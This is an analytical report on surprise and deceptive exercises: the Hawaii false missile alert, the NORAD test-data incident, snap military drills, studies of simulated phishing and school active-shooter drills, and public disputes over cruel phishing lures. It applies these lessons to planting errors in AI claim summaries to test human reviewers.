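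An exercise that everyone expects can also include surprises. DVIDS's *163d Attack Wing completes Combat Readiness Inspection, exercise Grizzly Talon* (2026) describes a nine-day inspection in California that included jammed radios and a 24-hour loss of power and computer networks. A claims office could similarly announce the week of an AI outage but not the hour.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile during a no-notice drill. Federal and state investigators published detailed accounts that agree on most of the events but not on why the alert went out.

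Hawaii's emergency management agency had been practising for a missile attack for months. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, a presentation to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), explains that the drill began with a mock call from the US military's Pacific Command. Warning officers then worked through a checklist and sent a test alert that was not supposed to reach the public. The agency regularly ran the drill without telling these officers in advance, to make it more realistic. Other emergency agencies told the FCC that they normally scheduled their drills and ran no-notice ones only in special circumstances.

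The midnight shift had completed one drill that morning without trouble. Its supervisor then decided to run another while the day shift was taking over, because this would be a difficult time to respond. She told the day supervisor, who misunderstood and thought the drill was only for the officers going home. The day supervisor was therefore not in position to watch the officers being tested.

At 8:05, the midnight supervisor called the warning centre and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it used the wording for a real attack, including the sentence "This is not a drill."

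| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The supervisor plays the recording to the warning officers |
| 8:07 | A day-shift officer sends a live missile alert to the public |
| 8:08 | The alert sounds on the officer's own phone, and the staff realise what has happened |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission, but this sends no correction to people who already have the alert |
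| 8:20 | The agency posts on social media that there is no missile threat |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones, televisions and radios |

The other warning officers heard "exercise" and understood that this was a drill. The officer who sent the alert reported hearing only "This is not a drill" and believing the attack was real. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state inquiry, adds that this officer did not recognise the caller's voice. It also records that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and that colleagues had worried about the officer's work for more than ten years.

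Early reports attributed the false alert to a wrong click. The software listed "Test missile alert" and "Missile alert" in the same drop-down menu and showed the same prompt before sending either, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which one person could answer alone. Wiley could not judge whether the officer had chosen the wrong menu item or had meant to send a real warning, because the officer refused to speak to the FCC. By April, the FCC had accepted the officer's account. Its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, states that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real".

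The answer affects how much the lack of notice contributed to the false alert. If the officer clicked the wrong line in the menu, the same thing could have happened in a drill announced a week earlier. If the officer believed the recording, advance notice would very probably have prevented the alert, because someone who expects a drill at 8:05 has a second reason to recognise it. The drill would then have failed because it was too convincing, since the officer did what the job required in a real attack.

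The inquiries also differ on the recording. Wiley says the supervisor departed from the agency's script, but Oliveira says the supervisor prepared the recording from the notification script in the agency's checklist manual. Oliveira recommends removing "This is not a drill" from the practice version. The contradiction may therefore have been in the agency's own documents, where any shift could have repeated it.

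### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency had not planned for a false alert and had no correction ready to send. The staff wrongly believed that they had to consult the federal emergency agency, FEMA, before issuing one. While they worked this out, so many people called the agency that some could not get through. The governor could have announced the error sooner on Twitter, but he didn't know his password.

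One early message to the county emergency offices was confusing. According to Oliveira's timeline, the supervisor told them at 8:09 that there was no missile threat and added, "this is a drill". That was true inside the warning centre, but by then the public had received a real alert.

The agency's earlier drills had not exposed the missing correction. Oliveira found records of 26 successful practice runs, but the drill covered only the first seven of the checklist's 20 steps and stopped before those for ending an alert. Another branch of the agency had already seen the need for an "all clear" message. Oliveira concluded that developing one in the previous two months would have prevented the long delay.

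The 26 clean runs were also weak evidence that the drill was safe. If every run carried the same independent risk p of a false alert, the chance of 26 clean runs would be (1 − p)²⁶, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 0.11. A drill that sent a false alert in about one run in nine could plausibly have produced the same record. A claims office that had run a few exercises without paying a claim by mistake would also have only weak evidence of safety, and should rely on safeguards it has tested separately.

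In December 2017, the agency ran three no-notice exercises with a written plan and a guide for evaluators, and reviewed the results afterwards. But individual shifts also ran their own drills outside this programme, including the one on 13 January, without set procedures for controlling them. In *Hawaii wasn't ready to handle missile threat alert*, Kelleher (2018) reports that a second state inquiry found a more basic problem: Hawaii had started testing the alerts before it had fully developed its plan for a missile attack.

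The agency suspended its missile drills and fired the officer. It also required advance notice to supervisors of all future drills, required two people to approve every alert or test, and prepared a correction message in advance. Drills can still surprise the warning officers under the notice rule. But the day supervisor had also received notice in January, in a short conversation during a handover, and misunderstood it. Advance notice to trusted agents is therefore useful only if it states who is being tested and when, and leaves enough time for questions. Oliveira also recommended a separate practice computer and an end to drills at shift changes.

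Among its many recommendations, the FCC's final report advised emergency workers to stop using "This is not a drill" in exercises (WLRN, 2018). It also recommended that agencies limit which employees can write or change drill messages, and plan how to use social media alongside official alerts (Honolulu Civil Beat, *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills*, 2018). Dropping "This is not a drill" makes an exercise a little less realistic, because officers no longer hear exactly what they would hear in an attack, but that seems a small loss compared with a false alert to an entire state.

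### Exercise data on live displays

A similar mix-up occurred on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. Screens there and at other US command centres, including the one at the Pentagon, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack on North America. Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system by mistake, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, the US government's auditor.

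Officers checked the radars and satellites that would have detected real missiles, and these showed none. They ruled out an attack within minutes, but fighters and the president's flying command post had already taken off. NORAD later built a separate facility for testing its software, so programmers no longer had to use computers connected to the warning system.

Nobody at NORAD was trying to surprise the officers on duty, so the incident is not evidence against no-notice exercises as such. It does share one fault with the Hawaii incident, in that exercise material without a reliable label entered a channel that people used for real warnings. The data on NORAD's screens had no label, and the recording in Hawaii had two that contradicted each other. NORAD's officers could check the data independently, whereas the officer in Hawaii could send the alert before speaking to anyone.

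A planted error in an AI summary is harder to label, because a label the handler can see would spoil the test. The claims office would need a hidden label that its payment software could read and use to hold back the affected decisions.

Even a hidden label can get lost when someone copies information out of a summary. A handler might copy the wrong date into an email to a surveyor, or another AI tool might read the altered summary and repeat the mistake in a fraud report. The copied text would carry no label, and its recipients would have no reason to doubt it. Before the exercise, engineers should therefore trace everywhere the summaries can go, and either block those routes or make sure the label stays with the text. They should also rehearse the correction, including how to find everyone who has seen the false information. Invented claims make the correction easier, since any message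 about a nonexistent claimant must come from the exercise.

Neither the Hawaii alert nor the NORAD warning can show how often no-notice exercises go wrong. Governments investigate drills that alarm the public but rarely publish anything about drills that go as planned, and armed forces have good reason to keep inspection results secret. The public record may therefore exaggerate the danger of a typical drill, although it also omits near misses that nobody reported. Investigators also know how events ended, which makes a confusing sentence in a script look more obviously dangerous than it did beforehand. The inquiries can still establish how an accident happened, and both describe faults that an organisation can look for before its own exercise.

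### Surprise exercises and neighbouring states

Military exercises can also alarm people who have no part in them. A government that sees thousands of troops moving towards its border can't easily tell whether they are practising or preparing to invade. The Vienna Document, an agreement among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, is meant to reduce this danger. Its 2011 version requires a state to notify the others at least 42 days before a large exercise, such as one involving 9,000 or more troops.

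As an exception, a state that gives the troops involved no advance notice of an exercise has to notify the other states only when the troops begin. A state must normally invite foreign observers to exercises with at least 13,000 troops, but for an unannounced exercise it must do so only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The exception exists because no army could surprise its own soldiers if 50-odd foreign governments had known the date for six weeks. But it also removes the early warning in the cases where a sudden movement of troops looks most threatening.

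Russia's large "snap" exercises caused a serious dispute over no-notice drills. On 26 February 2014, President Vladimir Putin ordered a surprise test of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, some of them near Ukraine. The next day, armed men seized the parliament building in Crimea, and Russia annexed the peninsula in March. Russian officials denied that the exercise was related to Ukraine. NATO governments came to regard it as cover for the Crimea operation and have since pressed for tighter rules on snap exercises. Russia has defended them as a legitimate way to check readiness and declined to negotiate a new version of the Vienna Document, which sets rules for notifying other states of military exercises.

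Surprise tests readiness better, as the American inspectors argued, but it also makes an exercise useful as cover for a real operation. Outsiders can't tell the two apart by watching the troops, because a realistic rehearsal and preparation for a real operation involve many of the same movements. They have to rely on the word of the government that ordered the exercise, and after Crimea few of Russia's neighbours were willing to do so.

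A claims office that doesn't want to test its security team can use the Vienna Document's compromise and notify the team when the first altered summary goes out. The notice should come from someone the team already knows and include a way to confirm it, since an attacker could also claim that strange output was part of an exercise.

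## Surveys and interviews on stress, morale and trust

An exercise that harms no outsiders can still upset the staff who go through it. Most research on this is about simulated phishing. Most employees asked about the tests approve of them, but some of the same employees report stress and lost confidence.

### Employees' reactions straight after a test

In *Simulated Stress*, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024) surveyed people immediately after an unannounced test. In January 2023, a manufacturing company with more than 16,000 employees sent each of them one of three fake emails. About 27% clicked the link, which opened a page that revealed the test and gave a short lesson. Another 18% reported the email with a button in their mail program. Both groups saw an invitation to an anonymous questionnaire, which 408 people completed.

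| Average answer | Clicked (309 people) | Reported (99 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress right now (1–10) | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day (1–10) | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Confidence in spotting phishing (1–5) | 3.56 | 4.10 |

Schöps and colleagues conclude that the test increased stress among those who clicked. The table only modestly supports this, because these people were no more stressed after clicking than they said they were on a normal day. Much of the gap between the groups comes from how calm the people who reported the email were. When asked directly whether their stress had changed, those who clicked said they felt slightly more stressed on average, and those who reported the email slightly less, each by about a quarter of a step on a five-step scale. A typical click therefore seems to have been mildly unpleasant.

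The difference in confidence is harder to interpret because nobody measured confidence before the test. Failing the test may have lowered people's confidence, or people who were already less confident may have been more likely to click. However, of the 196 people who clicked and answered the open questions, 18 said they now trusted their own judgement less.

Despite this, 82% of those 196 people called the campaign effective, as did 88% of the 72 people who had reported the email and answered the same questions. Schöps and colleagues also interviewed 21 employees, all of whom viewed the campaign positively. Some valued it as practice without repercussions, and more than half wanted fake emails more often. Five said the campaign had caused them stress. One person was annoyed to receive a fake email on the first day back after the New Year holiday.

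Approval and distress can evidently coexist, sometimes in the same person, because asking whether an exercise is useful is different from asking how people feel about it. Averages also hide a few severe reactions, so a company with 80% approval could still have done an employee real harm. One employee who had clicked wrote, "I now feel worthless within the company", and feared becoming ill.

### Who answers, and who is asking

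Only 5.4% of the employees who clicked on or reported a simulated phishing email completed the questionnaire (about 7% of those who clicked and 3% of those who reported). More than half the workforce did neither, and the researchers did not survey them. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, since angry employees may be keen to complain or may close the page immediately.

The employer's involvement probably made the answers more favourable. The invitation appeared as part of the company's own test, so some people may have suspected that the questionnaire was another trick. Those who did answer may have felt that they should speak well of a company programme, as Schöps and colleagues acknowledge. This applies even more to the interviews, because the participants had volunteered and the interviewer knew who they were. Researcher bias is a less likely explanation for the approval, since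 one of the researchers, Angela Sasse, is a prominent critic of such tests. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2020), she said that starting a campaign without informing staff is unfair and does not build trust in management.

Critics worry most about trust, but there is little direct evidence on it. Melanie Volkamer, who wrote an analysis of phishing campaigns with Sasse and others, argues in IT Pro's *How to patch your security without unravelling the relationship with your staff* that suspicion will spread, because employees whose company tricks them by email may conclude that "maybe they also try to trick me in other situations". This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measurement. In the manufacturing company, only two of the people who clicked mentioned mistrust in their written answers. However, this was a single test in a company that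 treats failure leniently, so it may not have done much damage, and the researchers did not follow anyone through repeated tests.

*To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) also mentions lost trust among the "hidden costs" of simulated phishing. However, the paper is about the work of preparing an organisation for a campaign, and it credits earlier researchers with pointing out the harm to trust and productivity. It should therefore not count as separate evidence that tests damage trust.

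### Punishment and the content of the lure

Much of the disagreement about phishing tests may arise because people are judging different programmes. *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, by Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, examined this in a July 2023 online experiment with 793 people in the UK who used technology at work. Each participant read one of 16 descriptions of a campaign that their company was supposedly planning and rated its acceptability from 1 to 10. The descriptions varied in whether employees had consented beforehand, whether the fake email promised a pay rise, and what happened to anyone who clicked.

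A campaign without consent, a promised pay rise or any consequences scored about 6.5. The table shows how each feature changed that score.

| Feature of the campaign | Change in acceptability |
|---|---|
| Employees consented beforehand | +0.9 |
| Email promises a pay rise | −0.5 |
| Clicking leads to training | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Clicking leads to an interview with the employee | −1.6 |
| Clicking leads to dismissal | −3.4 |

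Consent offset only about half of the objection to an interview and barely a quarter of the objection to dismissal. An employer that asks permission and then punishes people would probably be less popular than one that does neither. The experiment can't show whether people valued the permission itself or the notice that came with it, because anyone who consents to a test also knows that one may come.

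The effect of the promised pay rise is less certain, because it was significant in one of the researchers' analyses but not in another. It may also depend on circumstances that a short description can't reproduce. For example, a false promise of money presumably hurts more after real pay cuts, as some public disputes over phishing tests suggest.

Opinion was also divided. The average rating was 5.4, but the most common answers were at the two ends of the scale, where participants found their campaign fully acceptable or completely unacceptable. An employer that looks only at the average could wrongly conclude that most staff are mildly satisfied.

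CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, surveyed professionals who run security awareness programmes and found that over 90% of organisations used some kind of sanction: 63% informed the person's line manager, 51% made people repeat online training, 42% used disciplinary measures and 15% named and shamed people. The survey covered security risk management in general, so it does not show how often employers punish someone merely for failing a phishing test. Many organisations also offered rewards, such as certificates or public recognition.

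CREST then ran a laboratory experiment to test three responses to a click: a brief training message, a compulsory course and the loss of part of a performance payment. All three made people less likely to fall for phishing than a control group. But both the compulsory course and the lost payment made people more anxious, increased their mental workload and seemed less fair. The course also reduced how well they did their main task, while the brief message had none of these effects.

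The two experiments appear to disagree about training. Schwab and colleagues' participants accepted it as readily as having no consequence. A likely reason for the difference is that they only read about the training, whereas CREST's participants had to stop working and do it. An employer that asks staff in advance whether they would mind a course may therefore get too favourable an answer.

CREST's results also suggest that punishment may reduce mistakes, but it could still be a bad policy if a brief explanation works about as well without the anxiety. The experiment supports starting with an explanation, although a laboratory task with a small payment at stake can't show how employees would feel after months of tests.

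CREST also advises organisations not to run tests in secret, because people who discover them feel watched and come to see the security team as the enemy. The experiment did not test this advice, because it varied what happened after a mistake, not whether people had notice. Schöps and colleagues did not compare their unannounced campaign with an announced one either. The phishing research therefore provides more evidence about the effects of punishment than about the effects of giving no notice.

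### Active-shooter drills in schools

The most alarming figures on the emotional effects of drills come from the United States, where about 95% of public schools rehearse their response to an armed attacker. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked with Everytown, an organisation that campaigns against gun violence, to analyse social media conversations linked to 114 schools in the 90 days before and after a drill. Signs of depression rose by 39% and signs of stress and anxiety by 42%, according to Everytown's *The Impact of Active Shooter Drills in Schools*. The version published by ElSherief and colleagues in 2021 used 54 million posts from 33 states. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stop school shooting drills* (2022), also reports that signs of civic engagement rose by between 10% and 106%.

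According to Everytown's *Active Shooter Drills in Schools Methodological Note* (2020), these percentages measure changes in wording that indicates stress, anxiety or depression. A 39% rise does not mean that 39% more people became depressed. Some of the posts may have come from parents who were worried or angry about the drill, which would also fit the rise in civic engagement.

The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after an event with the earlier trend. If something else changed at the same time, such as a local threat that prompted the drill, its effect can be mistaken for the drill's. National news is less of a problem because the 114 schools are unlikely to have all held drills on the same day. Everytown's campaigning is a reason to look closely at the methods, but the changes are large and the study was peer reviewed. The study is reasonable evidence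 that drills distress school communities, though it does not show which part of a drill is responsible.

An unannounced drill can frighten people because it comes without warning, because it includes blank gunfire or fake blood, or because they believe the attacker is real. Some drills combine all three, so researchers would have to compare the same drill with and without notice to isolate the effect of surprise. *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), a review by a US National Academies committee at the request of Congress, found no study that had compared people's reactions to different types of drill in this way. Very few studies had looked at announced and unannounced drills at all, and none had looked at deception or high-intensity simulation. Only one study of any kind had randomly assigned participants.

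The National Academies committee called the evidence "limited and mixed", since some studies found that people felt better prepared and others that they felt more afraid. It nevertheless recommended that states ban deception and frightening realism in drills, and that schools announce every drill to students, staff and parents in advance. It based this advice on professional consensus, research on how children learn under stress, and accounts from schools, including at least one lawsuit by a teacher who said that an unannounced drill had given her post-traumatic stress disorder.

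That is a defensible basis for protecting children, who must attend school by law and gain no obvious benefit from being terrified, but a weaker one for rules about adults at work. The committee regarded schools as fundamentally different from other workplaces, and Congress had not asked it to judge whether drills save lives.

In one account from the committee's listening sessions, staff rattled classroom door handles during lockdown drills to check that the doors were locked, and some students found this distressing even though they knew it would happen. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that notice doesn't remove the effect of realism, so an announced drill with simulated gunfire could easily be worse than an unannounced one without it.

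The committee also distinguishes between surprising participants and deceiving them. The US Department of Education accepts drills in which participants don't know the exact time, provided that they know one is coming. The committee does not favour such drills, but says that if a school holds one, the organisers must explicitly say at the start that it is a drill. RAND's no-notice hospital exercise met this condition. An exercise that withdraws an AI tool could also meet it, but one with planted errors could not.

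### Shame, blame and monitoring in an AI exercise

We can't use the school figures to predict how upset claims handlers would be, because a wrong date in a claim summary won't make anyone fear for their life. An AI exercise mainly threatens a person's professional standing. The phishing studies are more relevant, but they provide much better evidence about blame than about shame or monitoring.

In interviews by Schöps and colleagues, one employee described feeling shame and two had seen it in coworkers. Planted errors might produce more shame, because spotting scams is a side duty for most employees, whereas assessing claims is a handler's job, and missing an error in a summary can look like incompetence. But the handler can reasonably say that the employer supplied the faulty tool and told everyone to use it. Nobody has measured which reaction is more common.

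It also matters whether people lose confidence in the assistant or in themselves. A handler who trusts the assistant less will probably open more claim files, but one who trusts their own judgement less might rely on the assistant more, which would defeat the purpose of the exercise. A debrief that explains how the summary was misleading and how many colleagues also missed the error seems more likely to reduce trust in the assistant, while only telling handlers that they failed could reduce their trust in themselves.

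The findings on blame apply best to AI failure exercises because they concern what an employer does after a mistake, rather than phishing itself. They suggest that handlers would tolerate a short explanation much better than an interview with a manager. The warnings and occasional courses that Hunter and colleagues propose are mild by these standards, but even a course could cause resentment if handlers have to fit it around a full queue of claims.

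Monitoring is the least studied of the three. CREST warns about surveillance but gives no figures. An AI exercise would involve closer monitoring than a phishing test, because the software would have to record what each handler did with each altered summary, which is part of their main work. The office could reduce the intrusion by giving management only the results for whole teams. It would lose little, since individual results are unreliable.

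Some people will still find a test much more distressing than others do. In *Drills or Distress?*, Temple, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found that among 2,033 students, those who were female or had a disability, probable anxiety or suicidal thoughts were more likely to be anxious after an active-shooter drill. The fear in an office exercise is different, but an office should expect similar variation and give handlers someone to talk to who does not manage them.

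An office that warns a random half of its handlers to compare failure rates could also measure how surprise affects morale, which none of the phishing studies did. An outside body would ask everyone, including those who missed nothing, how acceptable the exercise was. Ratings in Schwab and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of 3.34 points. With similar variation, the number of answers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

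n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3.34² / 1²

or about 175. With the 5.4% response rate at the manufacturing company, the employer would have to invite roughly 6,500 people to get 350 answers. If half of them replied, 700 would be enough.

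## Public disputes over deceptive tests

Most employees in the surveys accepted ordinary phishing tests, but a few tests angered staff so much that the employer had to answer for them publicly. The best-documented disputes concern fake offers of money or time off, a false report of Ebola on a university campus, and two hospital drills in which staff believed gunmen were in the building.

### Fake bonuses and days off

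On 23 September 2020, Tribune Publishing, which owned the Chicago Tribune and other American newspapers, emailed staff promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000. According to the email, quoted in CBS News' *Tribune workers got an email dangling a bonus*, the money came from "ongoing efforts to cut our costs". Those efforts had included furloughs, pay cuts and closed newsrooms. Employees who clicked learned that the email was a test and that they would have to take a course.

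Nine local units of the NewsGuild (2020), a journalists' union, called the email "utterly heartless" in a joint letter to the chief executive. They asked the company to apologize fully and not to require the training for people who had clicked. Tribune had already apologized and conceded that the topic was "misleading and insensitive", but the units complained that national media reported the apology before any of them heard it from the company.

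That December, GoDaddy, an American company that registers web addresses, emailed its staff an offer of a $650 holiday bonus as a phishing test. About 500 people failed, and two days later the security chief told them to retake a training course. Three employees passed the emails to The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site. GoDaddy had reported record customer growth that year while laying off or reassigning hundreds of people. Gadgets 360 reported that the company apologised and promised to "be more sensitive to our employees".

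In a phishing test on 21 April 2021, West Midlands Trains, a British rail operator, sent staff an email that thanked them for their work during the pandemic and offered a one-off payment. A link in the email led to a page that asked for their work login. *Anger over shocking Covid bonus stunt at West Midlands Trains*, published by the transport union TSSA, reproduces the email and a later message in which human resources admitted that the test used "both the promise of thanks and financial reward". TSSA pointed out that one employee had died of Covid-19, and demanded an apology and a real bonus. The company defended the test, telling City AM's *West Midlands Trains ‘scams’ its own staff* that the email went to managers, mostly in offices, and not to front-line staff. The union put the number of recipients at about 2,500, whereas NECN reported around 420.

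In June 2026, Newfoundland and Labrador Health Services, a Canadian health authority, ran a phishing test that offered employees an extra paid day off. Employees were in the middle of a difficult change to a new computer system, and the nurses' union said that burnout and staff shortages already made it hard to get leave, according to SC Media's *Canadian healthcare organization apologizes for insensitive phishing test* (2026). Staff learned the next day that the offer was false. At least one resigned over it, according to 444's *Fizetett szabadnapot ígérő kiberbiztonsági teszt miatt borultak ki az egészségügyi dolgozók Kanadában* (2026), a Hungarian report based on The Guardian's coverage. The interim chief executive apologised and ordered a review.

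### A false Ebola case

On Sunday 18 August 2024, staff at the University of California, Santa Cruz, received an email with the subject "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". It described an employee who had caught the virus on a visit to South Africa. The information security team had sent it as a phishing test. The campus health centre posted a correction the same day, titled *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024).

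On Monday the university's head of information security apologised. According to Lookout, a local news site, he acknowledged that the email had caused panic and spread harmful information about South Africa, and that it could undermine trust in public health messages. If the university ever has to announce a real outbreak, some people may remember the fake one and wait before they act, even if the email didn't insult them.

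### Staged gunmen in two hospitals

On 24 May 2010, as part of a drill, an off-duty police officer with a real but unloaded handgun walked into the intensive care unit of St. Rose Dominican Hospital's Siena campus in Nevada and forced eight employees into a break room. The Las Vegas Sun's *Hospital could face fine over terrorism drill gone awry*, which draws on the state's investigation, reports that he told them it was a drill after about five minutes but kept them there for another ten. The unit had 26 patients, and one of the employees had been clearing a patient's airway and could not go back to finish.

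The hospital first blamed a "disconnect" that had stopped staff from hearing about the drill. Its chief operations officer, Teressa Conley, later gave a different explanation in *Hospital drill goes wrong; gunman traumatizes staff*. Three organisers had kept the drill secret on purpose, against hospital policy, because staff had complained that earlier, announced drills weren't realistic. They had told the unit's nursing supervisor but instructed her to play along. When Conley rang to ask what was happening, the supervisor said she couldn't talk. Conley hurried to the unit and found the organisers outside its doors. They assured her that the staff inside knew it was a drill, so she did not insist on ending it.

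The drill had trusted agents and people with the power to stop it, but the organisers couldn't see into the break room and wanted the drill to feel real. Whoever can stop an exercise needs to see its effects, and probably shouldn't be the person who designed it.

The security director lost his job and the other two organisers lost their committee posts. Several employees sued. State inspectors later found no delay in patient care, but the first group to sue disputed this, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *ICU ‘drill’ — with real gun — was a lawsuit waiting to happen*. The hospital continued its drills under new rules, which *Lessons learned from terror drill too real* (2010) describes. Organisers must warn the unit, put up signs and not use real guns. Clinicians can postpone a drill if they are too busy, and any participant can stop one.

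The second case happened on 21 December 2022 at the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children near Detroit. A loudspeaker announcement warned of two men with AR-15 rifles who had fired shots. Staff barricaded doors, armed themselves and the children with whatever they could find, and messaged their families. Two unarmed employees were playing the intruders. Nobody had told the police, who responded to emergency calls from inside the building, drew their guns and surrounded the two men. Berg's *Michigan to pay $13M settlement after holding active shooter drill* reports that the safety coordinator, Derek Leppek, and a guard needed ten minutes to persuade officers to uncuff them.

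Leppek had told 11 colleagues at a safety meeting the day before to expect a drill within days. He told investigators that he ran it unannounced, as he would a fire drill. The comparison is poor, because people can obey a fire alarm without believing that somebody is trying to kill them. The danger from armed responders was already known. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that a police chief had refused to join a hospital drill with staged gunmen because someone with a concealed weapon might walk in and not know it was staged.

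The hospital's director apologised on the day of the drill. The state health department said its policies required hospitals to notify local emergency services, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Body cam video shows police response panic in active shooter drill* (2023). But its internal inquiry found too little evidence that any employee had broken a rule, and the state attorney general found no crime. The state agreed to pay $13 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the settlement in October 2024. AP's *Michigan is paying $13M after shooter drill terrified psychiatric hospital for kids* (2024) reports payments of roughly $60,000 for each of 50 children and an average of more than $50,000 for 90 employees.

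| Case | Lure or scenario | Notice | Reported harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribune, 2020 | Bonus of up to $10,000 | Regular tests, date secret | Anger after pay cuts | Apology |
| GoDaddy, 2020 | $650 holiday bonus | No warning reported | Anger after layoffs | Apology |
| West Midlands Trains, 2021 | Payment for pandemic work | Regular tests, date secret | Hurt over false thanks | Defended the test |
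| UC Santa Cruz, 2024 | Ebola case on campus | Periodic tests, date secret | Panic, false health information | Apology, review |
| Newfoundland, 2026 | Extra paid day off | No warning reported | Anger, at least one resignation | Apology, review |
| St. Rose, 2010 | Gunman takes hostages | A handful of insiders | Fear of death, patients left unattended | Organisers removed, secret drills ended |
| Hawthorn Center, 2022 | Two gunmen firing shots | 11 colleagues told to expect a drill | Trauma, staff held at gunpoint by police | Apology, $13 million settlement |

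### Surprise or exploitation

In the phishing cases, people objected mainly to the lure. TSSA's leader said that West Midlands Trains "could and should have used any other pretext". The president of the Newfoundland nurses' union accepted that staff need security education, and the Tribune units did not ask the company to stop testing. Tribune, West Midlands Trains and Santa Cruz all described their tests as routine, so keeping the date secret was not new.

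Alicia Riley, who studies infectious diseases at Santa Cruz, may be the clearest example of a critic who was not simply embarrassed at failing. Lookout reported that she recognized the Ebola email as fake and reported it. She received a reply congratulating her on spotting a simulated phishing email, but still complained that Ebola was an irresponsible topic. However, Mint's *Phishing tests, the bane of work life, are getting meaner*, published some months later, reported that she clicked on the link before she learned that it was a test.

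The fake rewards also resembled things employers had recently taken away or couldn't provide. Tribune had cut pay, and Newfoundland's nurses couldn't get time off. In *Cynical and shocking* (Gahir, 2021), a union official said that members at West Midlands Trains minded the false recognition more than the missing money. This may be why a promised pay rise made fairly little difference in Schwab and colleagues' experiment, where the campaign was imaginary.

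An ordinary test may cause trouble if it is badly timed. In ITPro's *‘They risk damaging confidence’*, a security consultant recalls a British police force that ran what he describes as a typical phishing test a week after announcing a restructure with likely redundancies. Officers were openly angry. A claims office could make the same mistake by planting errors just after telling handlers that AI will replace some of them. The handlers could easily think they were competing to keep their jobs.

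Some people are amused by deceptive tests. In South Korea, an employee posted online that their company had announced a phishing exercise and then sent a phishing email disguised as urgent instructions for it, which the employee opened. Asia Today's *안 열 수가 없네” 보안팀이 만든 역대급 해킹메일 훈련 화제* quotes many amused comments, though one joked about entrapment. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, and it is unclear whether people took the test in good humour because the company had given notice or because the email's subject was harmless.

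Lack of notice mattered much more in the hospitals, because staff who knew that the gunman was acting would not have expected to die. But the organisers could have kept the date secret without making anyone believe the gunman was real, much as RAND did in its no-notice hospital exercise. Staff at St. Rose and Hawthorn were terrified because the organisers kept up the pretence after the drill had started. The false missile alert in Hawaii was different because nobody had meant to deceive the public.

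### Copying real attackers

Employers usually defend cruel lures by pointing out that criminals use them. Tribune said it had fallen victim to such attacks before. A West Midlands Trains spokesman argued that "real cybercriminals will stoop to any lengths", so an effective test had to copy them. He also claimed that it was "fairly clear" from the email that it was a phishing exercise, but if so, the email did not imitate a real attack well.

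The defence has some merit. In the San Diego trial, an email about a fake vacation policy fooled far more people than one about a suspended Outlook account. An employer that avoids every subject people care about will get a reassuringly low failure rate and learn little about the emails most likely to fool its staff.

In April 2022, Oregon Health & Science University sent staff a simulated phishing email offering up to $7,500 for hardship caused by Covid-19. It had an unusually good excuse, because the wording came from a real scam that had already reached thousands of them, but it still had to apologise. Ehrlich (2022), in *OHSU falsely promises $7,500 to workers in phishing exercise*, quotes the university's admission that the real scam was exploitative and that "the attempt to educate members felt the same way". The university could have shown everyone the original email, labelled as a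 scam, and explained how to recognise it. This would have taught the same lesson, though it would not have measured how many people click.

Critics reply that an employer has duties to its staff that a criminal doesn't. It sets their pay, approves their leave and warns them of danger, so they need to be able to believe what it tells them about these things. A scammer's false bonus offer makes staff trust strangers' emails less, which is mostly useful, but the same offer from their employer makes them trust its own announcements less. Some of the employer's duties are legal, though the argument doesn't depend on the law.

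Employers also need a reason other than realism to decide which parts of an attack to copy, because realism sets no obvious limit. A real attacker would carry a real gun, and the organisers at St. Rose used one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Lessons Learned from GoDaddy's Email Phishing Simulation Debacle* suggests that employees should learn to deflect reasonable threats, but should not be responsible for stopping every threat. Spam filters and limits on what a stolen password can open could deal with some of the rest.

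An office that plants errors in AI summaries has less need of this defence, because it is imitating faults in its own tool rather than an enemy's tactics. It can usually plant a wrong date instead of a false report that a claimant's child has died, since either would show whether handlers open the file. If the assistant does make distressing mistakes, engineers can test for those without involving the handlers. Sjouwerman (2020), in *Tribune Publishing apologizes for fake bonus offer in phishing-simulation email*, recommends trying a doubtful phishing test on a small group first. A staff representative could likewise read planted errors beforehand, since someone who knows the office's recent grievances may notice a problem that an engineer or an outside contractor would miss.

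### Tests that stay out of the news

These disputes show how deceptive tests can cause harm, but not how often. Sjouwerman, whose company KnowBe4 supplied the software Tribune used, says that the tests rarely go wrong. He was selling them, but KnowBe4 was sending more than 10 million simulated phishing tests a month in 2020, so even several hundred public scandals a year would be few by comparison.

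Dividing the known scandals by the number of tests would still understate the rate of harm. A test usually becomes news only if someone is willing and able to publicize it. Tribune's staff included reporters with a large audience on Twitter, unions spoke for the workers at West Midlands Trains and in Newfoundland, and GoDaddy's employees leaked the emails. A shop assistant without a union who felt humiliated by a fake bonus might tell only their family. News coverage also favours offensive lures, so it would probably miss a quieter resentment of being tested without notice, even if that were common.

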